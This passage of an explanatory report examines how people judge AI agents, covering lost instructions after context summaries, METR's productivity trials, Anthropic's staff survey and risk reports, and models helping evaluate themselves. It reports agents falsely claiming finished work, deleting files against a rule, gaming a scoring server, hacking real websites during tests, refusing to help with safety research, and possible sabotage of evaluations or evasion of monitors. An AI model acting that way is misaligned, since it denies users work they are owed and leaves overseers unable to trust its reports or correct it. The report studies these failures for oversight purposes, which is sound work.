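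Reminding the agent of the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one session, the summary had omitted the rule and changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

Wang and colleagues also tested other instructions of this kind in chats, research and work with tools. In long sessions, the summaries kept only 17% of them on average. In one set of much shorter sessions of about 10,000 tokens, some summaries kept around 90%. A short trial can therefore make an agent look much safer than it will be on a longer job. To fix this, the researchers used a separate program that lists the user's standing instructions and adds them back after each summary, which preserved more than 90%.

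Ordinary scored tests can miss this fault too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules against cheating, such as not copying the original. On average, the first summary left out about one rule, and the tenth left out about two. But compacting earlier made little difference to the scores of the two models with the largest context windows that compacted often enough to test. The score measures whether the rebuilt program works, and an agent can reread its own files to see what remains to be done, but it can't recover a forgotten rule from them.

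Salle and colleagues found that summaries of real coding sessions lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. In their tests, the cheating began before the first summary, so they did not show that losing a rule makes an agent cheat.

### Work that looks finished

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, drew on his heavy use of AI agents in his April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, often on long, difficult tasks that were hard to check. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while reporting that they had finished.

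In one case Greenblatt asked an agent to set up new computers with an existing script. The script failed and printed errors, but the agent reported that the job was done. He found out when he tried to use the machines. Another time he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled several tasks at once. It wrote new functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests all passed because they were testing the old code.

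A direct question often exposed the problem. When Greenblatt asked whether the agent had completed all its instructions, it typically answered right away that it had not. In another case, he had an agent write questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, and it accidentally included the result of one step in the question. It didn't mention the mistake when he asked for a sample of the data, but pointed it out immediately when he asked whether there were any issues.

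Greenblatt thought the system cards for these models would lead readers to expect much better behaviour. He suggested that his tasks were unusual, that Anthropic had tuned its models too closely to its own measurements and its staff's experience, and that commercial pressure or other biases might have contributed.

His individual examples are convincing because they did not depend on his impressions, since anyone could check whether a computer worked. His broader conclusion is less certain because he did not count how often each problem occurred across a fixed set of tasks, and he admitted that he often could not tell whether a model was misaligned or just not good enough at the job. Someone who studies misalignment for a living may also be quicker to see it in sloppy work. He called it "somewhat ironic" that he wrote the essay with more help than usual from Opus 4.6.

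He also made predictions that others can check. He gave a 70% chance that these problems would be much rarer within a year on tasks of similar difficulty for the models of the day, and a 45% chance that they would be almost gone. He expected them to last longest in work that even experts struggle to judge.

### When use changes the user

Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues against other people who use AI every day. Many of them, especially staff at AI companies, think current models are well aligned. One such employee praised the essay in a comment on the forum LessWrong and did not dispute its particular claims, but objected to what it left out. Both sides may be describing their own experience accurately. Greenblatt expected far fewer problems for someone who works closely with a model on ordinary programming, much as Microsoft's programmers had fewer complaints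 about Windows NT than their customers did.

More hours of use would not necessarily settle the disagreement, because use can also affect the user's judgement. A chatbot can do this with words, much as the drugs that Leary's team took with their prisoners could do it chemically. LaMDA's replies to Lemoine included "I like you, and I trust you", and after Google cut off his access to LaMDA, he wrote on his blog that he missed it. GPT-4o's users rewarded it for agreeing with them. Even Greenblatt, who was looking for faults, described a "slippery" feeling of making good progress and realising only later how little the model had done.

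Familiarity can mislead people even without flattery. Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. It will usually do well on short tasks, and its user will reasonably come to trust it. But if the errors are independent, it will complete a 20-step job without a mistake only 36% of the time. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer quoted by Goldman, used the same figures to explain why agents struggle with long projects.

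The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more autonomy. Some of this added trust may be justified, since the product has improved and people learn which jobs suit it. But users who stop checking each step will miss many small errors, and may notice a large one only when it is already doing damage, as Yue did when she saw her emails disappearing.

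## How well users judge what an AI model does for them

Yue could see her emails disappearing, but people who use AI at work often have to judge less visible effects, such as how much time it saves them. In early 2025 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, compared how long programmers took with and without AI, and asked them what difference they thought it made. The programmers took longer with AI but believed it had saved them time. A year later Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to decide that a new model had not crossed a safety threshold.

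### The 2025 trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on the established open-source projects they worked on. Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing anyway, such as fixing a bug, and split up the large ones so that each would take an hour or two. For each of the 246 jobs, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and two of Anthropic's models from that time.

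Before they started, the programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The jobs actually took 19% longer with AI.

Permission to use AI was assigned at random, so programmers could not save it for easy jobs or use it only when they were stuck, either of which would have biased the comparison. They could not be blinded, because they knew whether they were using AI. But they expected AI to make them faster, and that expectation alone would probably have speeded them up, as it apparently did for Webber when he recognised the alcohol in his drink.

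With only 16 programmers, the data were consistent with a slowdown of anywhere from 2% to 39%. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the programmers were wrong to think they had been 20% faster. METR (2025) therefore considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much safer summary of the trial than "AI slows down developers".

The researchers also examined 21 features of the trial that might have caused the slowdown, including the size of the projects, their quality standards and the programmers' experience with AI tools. Someone who has worked on the same code for five years may gain little from an assistant that is new to it. A beginner, or an expert starting a new project, might have done better with the same tools.

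### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

| Programmers | Time per job with AI | Range consistent with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same people in the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
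| 47 new people in the second trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

These figures probably understate how much AI helped. The trial required people to do about half of their tasks without AI, and a growing number refused to take part on those terms. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR they had not submitted certain tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

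Suppose AI halves the time a programmer needs for half of her jobs and makes no difference to the rest. If the jobs are all equally long, it saves her a quarter of her time. But if she submits to a trial only the jobs on which AI makes no difference, the trial will show no time saved.

Some of the programmers were also less likely to finish a job if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those jobs. If people give up on the hardest jobs when AI is not allowed, the jobs they finish will make working without AI look quicker than it is. Jobs had also become harder to time, because a programmer might give one to an agent and do something else until it finished. It was unclear whether to count the forty minutes the agent took or the five she spent on it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to accept the rules.

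METR concluded that its figures were a poor guide to how much AI now helps programmers. Based on conversations with them, METR thought AI probably sped them up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. That judgement rests partly on the kind of self-report the first trial had discredited. The measurements support it only weakly. The best estimate for the returning programmers changed from a slowdown to a speed-up, but the data were still consistent with AI slowing them down by up to 9%. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI made people between 5% and 25% faster, depending on the programmer and the job. METR measured the 2025 slowdown with older tools, and that result is probably out of date.

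It is less clear whether people still misjudge AI's effect on their speed as badly as they did in METR's first trial. To METR's knowledge, no other study has both asked people how much AI speeds them up and measured the effect.

METR is considering several new study designs. It could run shorter, better-paid trials that people would be more willing to complete, or give everyone the same tasks so nobody can withhold any. It could also assign each person to use AI for all tasks or none. That would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but even more people might refuse to take part.

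### Why people misjudge the time

The trials did not show why programmers overestimated the benefit, but one likely reason is that waiting for a model to write code is less tiring than writing it. If a programmer spends ten minutes describing what she wants, twenty waiting and thirty correcting the result, she may remember the hour as shorter than it was because it was easy. One person in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The comparison works for effort but not necessarily for time, since a car in heavy traffic can be slower than walking.

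A programmer also does each job only once, so if she finishes one in an hour with AI, she can only guess how long it would have taken her without it. Brown-Séquard had the same difficulty in judging the effects of his injections. METR could compare the average time for many jobs done with AI to the average for many done without it, but nobody can do that from memory while also choosing which jobs to do with AI.

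People may also answer a different question from the one the researcher has in mind. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median estimate was that AI let respondents work three times as fast. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers can be true. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an afternoon and correctly say that it would have taken her a week by hand, but AI has not saved her a week if she would never have spent that long on it.

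Looking back, the median respondent thought AI had made her work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown. Both results can be true, because they came from different people and different measures. But METR had reasons to think some of the answers were too high. Seven people said in answer to at least two questions that AI made their work at least ten times as valuable. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

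METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have corrected for an error they knew about from the trial, or they may have overcorrected. The survey had no outside measurement to show which. METR asked about value in three different ways and the answers roughly agreed, but this mainly shows that people were consistent, and consistent answers can still be wrong.

### Sixteen employees and a safety threshold

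Anthropic has used its employees' opinions to help decide how dangerous its models are. One concern is that AI could speed up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep up. In early 2026 its rules therefore included a threshold for a model that could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". If a model crossed that threshold, the company had to argue in writing that it had identified and controlled the risks from misaligned goals.

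Claude Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's automated tests of research skill that they could no longer rule out its ability to replace an entry-level researcher. So Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, asking them whether the model could replace one with better tools and three months of work. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

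Some of those five had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gave the final count as none out of 16, but added that some respondents thought the model could do the job with powerful enough tools.

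Some evidence supported that view. On a test of speeding up a program, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold improvement with Anthropic's standard tools and a 427-fold improvement with experimental ones. Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and prepared the written case on misalignment that its rules would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

Respondents also said that the model sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some help, and several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job. But they said it missed simple solutions, struggled to change a plan in response to new information and lost track of large bodies of code. Their estimates of how much it raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. The comments are probably better evidence than these estimates because, like Greenblatt's account of the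 computers that did not work, they describe events that someone saw.

Anthropic's earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of its models. These users know the models best, but they may use them heavily because their work is unusually easy to automate. This time the company deliberately included staff from general research and maintenance, which made the group more representative but may have added people with less experience of the model.

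Anthropic soon used the survey to support a broader claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first of a series in which the company sets out every few months how much danger it thinks its models pose. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low" and described Opus 4.6 as "far from" being able to automate all the work involved. Automating all of that work is a higher bar than replacing one junior researcher, but the main evidence was still the survey of 16 people.

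### METR's review in May 2026

Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and other unpublished material so it could review this part of the report. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think the report had shown this.

One of METR's most serious complaints was about the answers people could choose from. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought there was a 1% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to give the same answer as someone who thought there was a 45% chance. If all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%, which few people would call very low, Anthropic would still have reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold.

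METR also doubted, because of its trial, that staff could accurately judge what the model could do. The programmers in the 2025 trial thought AI was more useful than it was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they should have been too ready to say that the model could replace a colleague, so their doubts that it could would be reassuring. But for the survey, staff had to judge what the model might do after three months of improvements to its tools, which is harder than judging their own speed. METR was especially sceptical of answers about this from people who had not spent much time with the model.

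The survey's framing may have pushed staff towards answering no. It opened with a statement that the survey was one of the company's main inputs on "ruling out or in" the next safety level. The most important question was in a table about the abilities of a junior researcher "that we don't expect to see" in the model within three months. METR thought this might lead people to understate what the model could do. Staff may also have had a reason to understate it because they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, although METR did not make that argument.

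METR considered both the framing and the messages to the five people who had given worrying answers to be minor problems. It had seen only summaries of those conversations and had no reason to think that anyone had applied strong pressure. But even a polite message can make someone reconsider, and Anthropic had not asked the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction, so the follow-up could lower the number of yes answers but not raise it.

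One of the five had never changed their answer. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted the missing reply as a no. METR called this a miscount. It said a more accurate summary was that, after the follow-up, 15 people had put the chance below 50% and one had not directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report, and published a second version of the review that took the correction into account.

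METR also thought 16 people were too few. Even if one in six of Anthropic's technical staff believed the model could do the job, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about one time in twenty. But a larger sample would not help much if the question was bad, since 160 people could all choose "less than 50%" for different reasons.

METR's last major objections were to the argument itself. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without giving a reason to expect that AI research would be automated first. It had also assumed there was little danger until a model could do everything. METR pointed out that if AI wrote all the code, ran all the experiments and analysed all the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still become dangerously fast.

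METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had seen only the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the model's months of public use without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic privately gave METR examples of the model's mistakes and other data, which helped, but METR still thought it needed the outside evidence. The months of public use could not have justified the decision to release the model, because they came after it.

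### A new threshold and more polls

In July 2026 Anthropic changed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic must now observe or expect its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. This answered METR's objection that progress could speed up dangerously before a model could do everything. It also reduced the need for opinions, since a company can track its models' test scores over time.

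The new threshold appears in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, in which the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

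In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might already have crossed the threshold, which is meant to give an early warning. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation, thought Anthropic had crossed it by November. Anthropic said in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

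Anthropic's surveys have grown, but not all of them have become more careful. By the time METR's first review came out, Anthropic had polled 130 people on the workplace chat program Slack for Claude Mythos, a later model than Opus 4.6. In October 2026, staff voted in informal Slack polls by adding emoji to a message. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. People can't explain their answers with an emoji, and they can see how their colleagues have voted before they choose.

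METR, which had just spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic, treated these polls as very loose evidence. Most of its team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. A researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still wait as long for a model to train, and may learn nothing from the result, so the two figures don't conflict.

Counting what people produce can mislead in the same way. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day to its shared programs as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this did not make its researchers eight times as productive. For example, if a researcher spends half her time coding and each project still needs as much thinking and reading as before, even instant coding could at most double the number of projects she finishes.

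### What a better survey would ask

Surveys are still useful because staff see work that automated tests leave out. Most of these tests use short, well-defined tasks that a computer can mark. An engineer who has worked with a model for a month knows whether it can keep to a plan for a week, or notice that a change will break something no test covers. Anthropic argued that measuring how AI affects its real research might be cheaper than building a fixed set of tests, and eventually more accurate. METR also wants AI companies to keep running surveys, which are quick and cheap, while trials like its own are getting harder to run.

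METR advises letting people give any percentage, or at least offering an answer such as "less than 1%". The wording should be neutral and not mention what the company expects. The company should survey more people and report how long each had used the model and with what tools. Readers could then see whether the people who knew the model best were also the most worried.

Questions about productivity should cover the value of the work as well as its speed. METR suggests putting these questions to managers or to staff who study productivity, because they can compare many people's work. This might help, but a manager who bases her view of AI's usefulness on what the programmers tell her will repeat their mistakes. Her answer would be more independent if she compared what the team finished before and after it began using the tools.

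To check for misunderstandings, a company could question a random selection of respondents, regardless of how they answered. It should report missing answers as missing. Someone outside the team releasing the model could ask the questions and keep respondents' names private, which would make it easier for employees to give unwelcome answers.

Even with these changes, a company would need to compare at least some of the answers with measurements to know whether they are right. It could ask a few dozen staff to estimate how much AI speeds them up, then time them on a set of jobs, allowing AI on a randomly chosen half. If these staff overestimated the benefit by similar amounts, the company could adjust everyone else's answers. Giving everyone the same jobs would stop people from keeping jobs they dread doing without AI out of the test.

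METR also wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts with their later answers. In its 2026 survey, the median respondent expected AI to make their work 2.5 times as valuable by March 2027. Answers given then will still be opinions, but they will show whether people's forecasts match their later impressions. METR has suggested a more demanding test for people who say they could hardly work without AI. It would ask how much money they would want in return for giving up AI for a month, and then take AI away from some of them.

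## AI models that help build and run their own evaluations

Anthropic relied on a staff survey for Opus 4.6 because its automated tests could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Those tests were not independent of the model either, since Opus 4.6 had helped repair the software behind them. Developers now use AI models at every stage of an evaluation, sometimes including the model under test.

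### From the first task to the final report

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new agent deletes files without permission. Someone has to write tasks that deleting files would make easier, such as freeing space on a full disk that holds a folder of old photographs, and code that sets up a simulated computer, passes the agent's commands to it and records what happens. The developer runs each task many times because a model's behaviour varies. A grader marks each recording, an analyst calculates how often the agent deleted files without permission, and someone writes the report that executives read before they decide whether to release the agent.

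| Stage | Example of a model's part in it |
|---|---|
| Writing tasks | In automated audits, one model invents situations in which to test another |
| Writing and repairing test code | Claude Opus 4.6 debugged the software for its own evaluations |
| Running the tests | A model plays the user in a simulated conversation |
| Scoring | AI graders mark the recordings |
| Analysis | Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex helped diagnose test results |
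| Reporting | Claude Mythos 5 reviewed a draft report on its own risks |

A mistake at one stage can pass through all the later ones. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 runs, and 50 runs crash. The crashes include 10 of the 20 runs with misbehaviour, because deleting the wrong file often breaks the simulated computer. A model cleaning up the results might drop the crashed runs, which would lower the measured rate of misbehaviour from 2% to about 1%. The grader and the analyst could then make no mistakes and still report the wrong rate, because half of the misbehaviour is missing from their data.

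A tired engineer could make the same repair, but a colleague can ask her the next day why she did it. If nobody has read the model's change, people won't know to ask about it.

### Two announcements in one week

In the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluation process "increasingly relies on our models". Staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively through Claude Code to debug the evaluation software, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could influence "the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It also said that hurried teams might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

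Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case. It believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful aims that a model pursues consistently, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. It was monitoring the risk and developing ways to reduce it, but did not say in this passage which tests the model had worked on or how carefully anyone had read its changes.

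Both reasons are about sabotage. Neither protects against an honest mistake, such as dropping the crashed runs, and honest mistakes are probably much more common.

OpenAI went further in the same week and advertised its model's help. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) described the new programming model as the company's first that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff had used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) said that headlines claiming Codex had built itself were overstated, because some other software companies were already using AI for similar jobs. That is a fair point about how much the model did, but at most of those companies the AI was not helping to test itself.

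In one of OpenAI's examples, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per user instruction. The model itself devised simple text searches to count clarifying questions, positive and negative replies, and signs of progress. It ran them on all the records of the trial and wrote a report with its own conclusion. OpenAI relayed the finding that users were happier because the agent understood them better, made more progress and asked fewer questions.

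The records came from real users, so anyone at OpenAI could repeat the count by another method. But an agent may ask fewer questions because it understands its instructions or because it guesses, and the two are hard to tell apart with a simple text search. The trial also produced many results that OpenAI called unusual and counter-intuitive. A data scientist analysed them with help from the model, which summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes. OpenAI presented all this as a gain in speed and did not mention the risk that Anthropic had named.

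### Is Anthropic's reasoning circular?

Anthropic's second reason is partly circular. If Opus 4.6 had harmful goals and had hidden them by altering its tests, Anthropic would still have found no evidence of them.

The problem is less severe than Roxanne's, because her check would have passed even a faulty fuel gauge, whereas Opus 4.6 could have failed any test it had not altered. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the model had such goals, and that sound tests would detect them 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would then reduce the chance to about 1%. If a misaligned model had a 50% chance of disabling the tests, they would detect it only 40% of the time, and a clean result would reduce the chance to about 3%. If it was certain to disable them, the chance would stay at 5%. Anthropic's finding is therefore some evidence that the model lacks such goals, but the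 strength of that evidence depends on how easily the model could have interfered with the tests.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published a few days after Opus 4.6 was released, claims that the model was unable to undermine the alignment assessment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. If that is true, the circularity does little harm. Some of the evidence for the claim also comes from outside the tests, since Greenblatt and the staff in Anthropic's survey had seen the model do poorly on long tasks. But changing one line in one test is a much shorter task, and Anthropic had also found that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without alerting automated monitors.

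The first reason, about Anthropic's training methods, depends less on what Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic based this reason in the sabotage report on experience with earlier models, what the training rewards, and how hard researchers had found it to make a subtly misaligned model on purpose. This background is useful, but much of what Anthropic knows about its earlier models comes from testing them in similar ways.

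Outside groups that tested Opus 4.6 provided some of the evidence, and METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the sabotage report. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, that outside testers now get only days with a new model.

Outside checks are strongest for claims about a model's skills, and harder to do for claims about its goals. The ARC Prize Foundation, for example, tested Opus 4.6 on visual puzzles that the foundation keeps private, and the model solved 69% of the harder kind. If a fault in Anthropic's software had greatly inflated the model's reasoning scores, results like this would probably have exposed it.

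Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers suppressed the activity that seemed to represent the model's awareness of being tested, then checked whether it behaved worse. Internal activity may be harder for a model to disguise than its answers, though the researchers still depended on the company's own software. Anthropic could get more independent evidence by rerunning a sample of the alignment tests with code that no Claude model had written or edited. Like Wheeler's unrelated compiler, this code could be slow and basic, as long as it did not share the suspected fault.

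### Faults that stayed in the tests

Anthropic later corrected some of the scores in the Opus 4.6 system card. One test, BrowseComp, asks a model to find obscure facts online, and the model sometimes reached an answer in a way the designers had not intended. Anthropic improved its method of detecting these cases and found three that it had missed, which lowered the best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version with several agents working together, Anthropic flagged 11 answers. After staff blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the agents still got eight right. The errors were small, but nothing in the original results had shown that the first method was missing cases.

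In a more serious fault, agents in some of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations had access to the real internet when they were supposed to be in a simulation. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Mowshowitz counts three cases in which they hacked real websites. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar says the first incident happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

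According to Anthropic's account, quoted in the letter, Claude Mythos 5 worked out that publishing a certain software package would be an attack if its surroundings were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. This reasoning was in the records, and anyone who had read it would have had good reason to check the internet connection.

It doesn't matter for this purpose whether people or models set up the tests. When Anthropic said in February that it had found no evidence of dangerous goals, it was relying on its ability to notice such evidence in records like these.

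### Claude reviews a report on Claude

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. It also published Claude's review of the assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, for the 24-minute review, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal documents, Slack channels and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily concealed anything the company knew.

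Claude began by noting that it was "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the assessment candid and largely faithful to the record, but judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has seen a test in training may do well on it without behaving well elsewhere.

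Claude also objected that Anthropic had removed all mention of an incident that Claude considered among the most informative about its models' alignment. Claude thought the company could have described the incident in general terms. It also disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk level.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that, with more time, the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail. It published the report without delaying it or restoring the incident it had removed. The review still gave readers information they would not otherwise have had.

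Claude's praise of the assessment should count for less than its criticisms. A misaligned model would have a motive to call the assessment faithful, and so might a well-behaved model too eager to agree with its developer. The criticisms are more useful because Anthropic's staff could check whether the system had failed and whether the evaluations had leaked. But a few accurate criticisms don't show that the review was complete, because a model hiding a serious problem could still report minor ones.

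Outside reviewers also depended on what Anthropic gave them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the same part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, so they could judge the argument but not rerun the tests behind it. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

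Anthropic has since given Claude more checking to do. Mowshowitz's commentary describes a system in which Opus 4.6 and the later Opus 4.8 check records of the company's internal AI use for suspicious behaviour. A second stage filters out false alarms, and staff read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. Opus 4.8 also reviews changes to the company's code, and a Mythos model checks whether training exercises might teach models to seek power.

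Using an older model to monitor a newer one separates the checker from the subject, but the two may overlook the same things because they come from the same company and probably learned from much of the same data. It also matters how much people check the checker's work. When Anthropic found that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, it had Claude Sonnet 5 search them for misuse. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This review could reveal false alarms, but not misuse that Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

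In the more recent system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low and reported that outside tests by METR were consistent with this rating. It also kept the risk from misalignment at "low".

### Nine copies of Claude do alignment research

Models can also do safety research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported giving nine copies of Opus 4.6 a research problem to solve. The problem stands in for one that people may face later, how to train an AI system more capable than they are.

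In the experiment, a small language model stood in for the human teacher and a larger one for the capable student. On the main task, the student judged which of two chatbot answers was better, but it could learn only from the small model's often mistaken judgements. The researchers scored each training method by how much of the gap in accuracy between teacher and student it closed. For example, if the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would be right 80% of the time after learning from correct answers, a method that gets the student to 70% closes half the gap and scores 0.5.

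Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days. They proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They worked a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison makes the agents look somewhat better than they are. The researchers had only tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to a scoring server as often as they liked. The researchers acknowledged that this in effect let the agents practice on the final test.

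A better test is whether the methods work on new tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming. The researchers could adjust the methods' settings for the new tasks but not change the methods themselves.

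Anthropic also tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with its full-scale training system. The result improved by half a point, which could easily have been chance. In its summary, Anthropic calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues report that it was one that had scored 0.78, so the best method may still be untried at that scale.

### How the agents gamed the score

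The agents could not see the correct answers, but they inferred them in several ways. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually right, so it told the student to choose that answer and ignore the teacher. On programming problems, where the student had to judge whether a piece of code worked, agents ran the code. They also identified which pieces of code came from the same AI model and which models tended to be right.

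Some agents used the scoring server to discover the answers. They changed one answer and resubmitted the whole set. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. They did this for the five questions they were least sure about. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a student model from different random starting points, kept the luckiest and used it to train the next generation.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

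The tricks worked even on the harder or unfamiliar questions that Wen and colleagues had included in each test, which should have exposed methods that did not really work. The most common answer to a hard mathematics problem, for example, is often right. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that used such tricks, though neither publication gives a count. The researchers had chosen the chat task for the main contest because it was harder to game, and they recommended testing any winning idea on entirely new data. Anthropic added that people should inspect the agents' methods as well as their scores.

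For part of their analysis, the researchers had Claude sort the agents' ideas into eleven types, to see whether the agents were all trying the same thing, and rate how complicated the code was. These ratings did not affect the main score, but they were another case of Claude assessing Claude's work.

In a follow-up study, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public tests for problems such as deception and flattery. Because a model can improve on a deception test without becoming more honest, the researchers also used Petri, an automated audit that holds longer conversations with the model. The best training method still improved results on Petri. This is better evidence than the public tests alone, though Petri uses AI models to conduct the conversations and grade them.

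### Would a model sabotage safety research?

The agents in April were trying to get a high score. A misaligned model might instead try to make the research fail, for instance because a better method would expose it. Anthropic lists such sabotage among the main ways its models could cause a catastrophe. A model might do slightly worse work on every safety project, which would be hard to prove, or undermine a particular one.

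The UK AI Security Institute tested whether several models would sabotage safety research when working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company. It confirmed no cases of sabotage. Some Claude models often refused to help with the research, which slows the work but is obvious to the researchers. The result is somewhat reassuring, but a model that recognised the simulation might have behaved better than it would in a real company.

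Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations, designed to elicit misbehaviour, in which leading models secretly changed code or mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. Mislabelling is especially relevant to evaluations, because a developer that uses a model to label transcripts may never read most of them. The simulations show that models can do these things, but not how often they would do them in ordinary work.

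### How much to hand over

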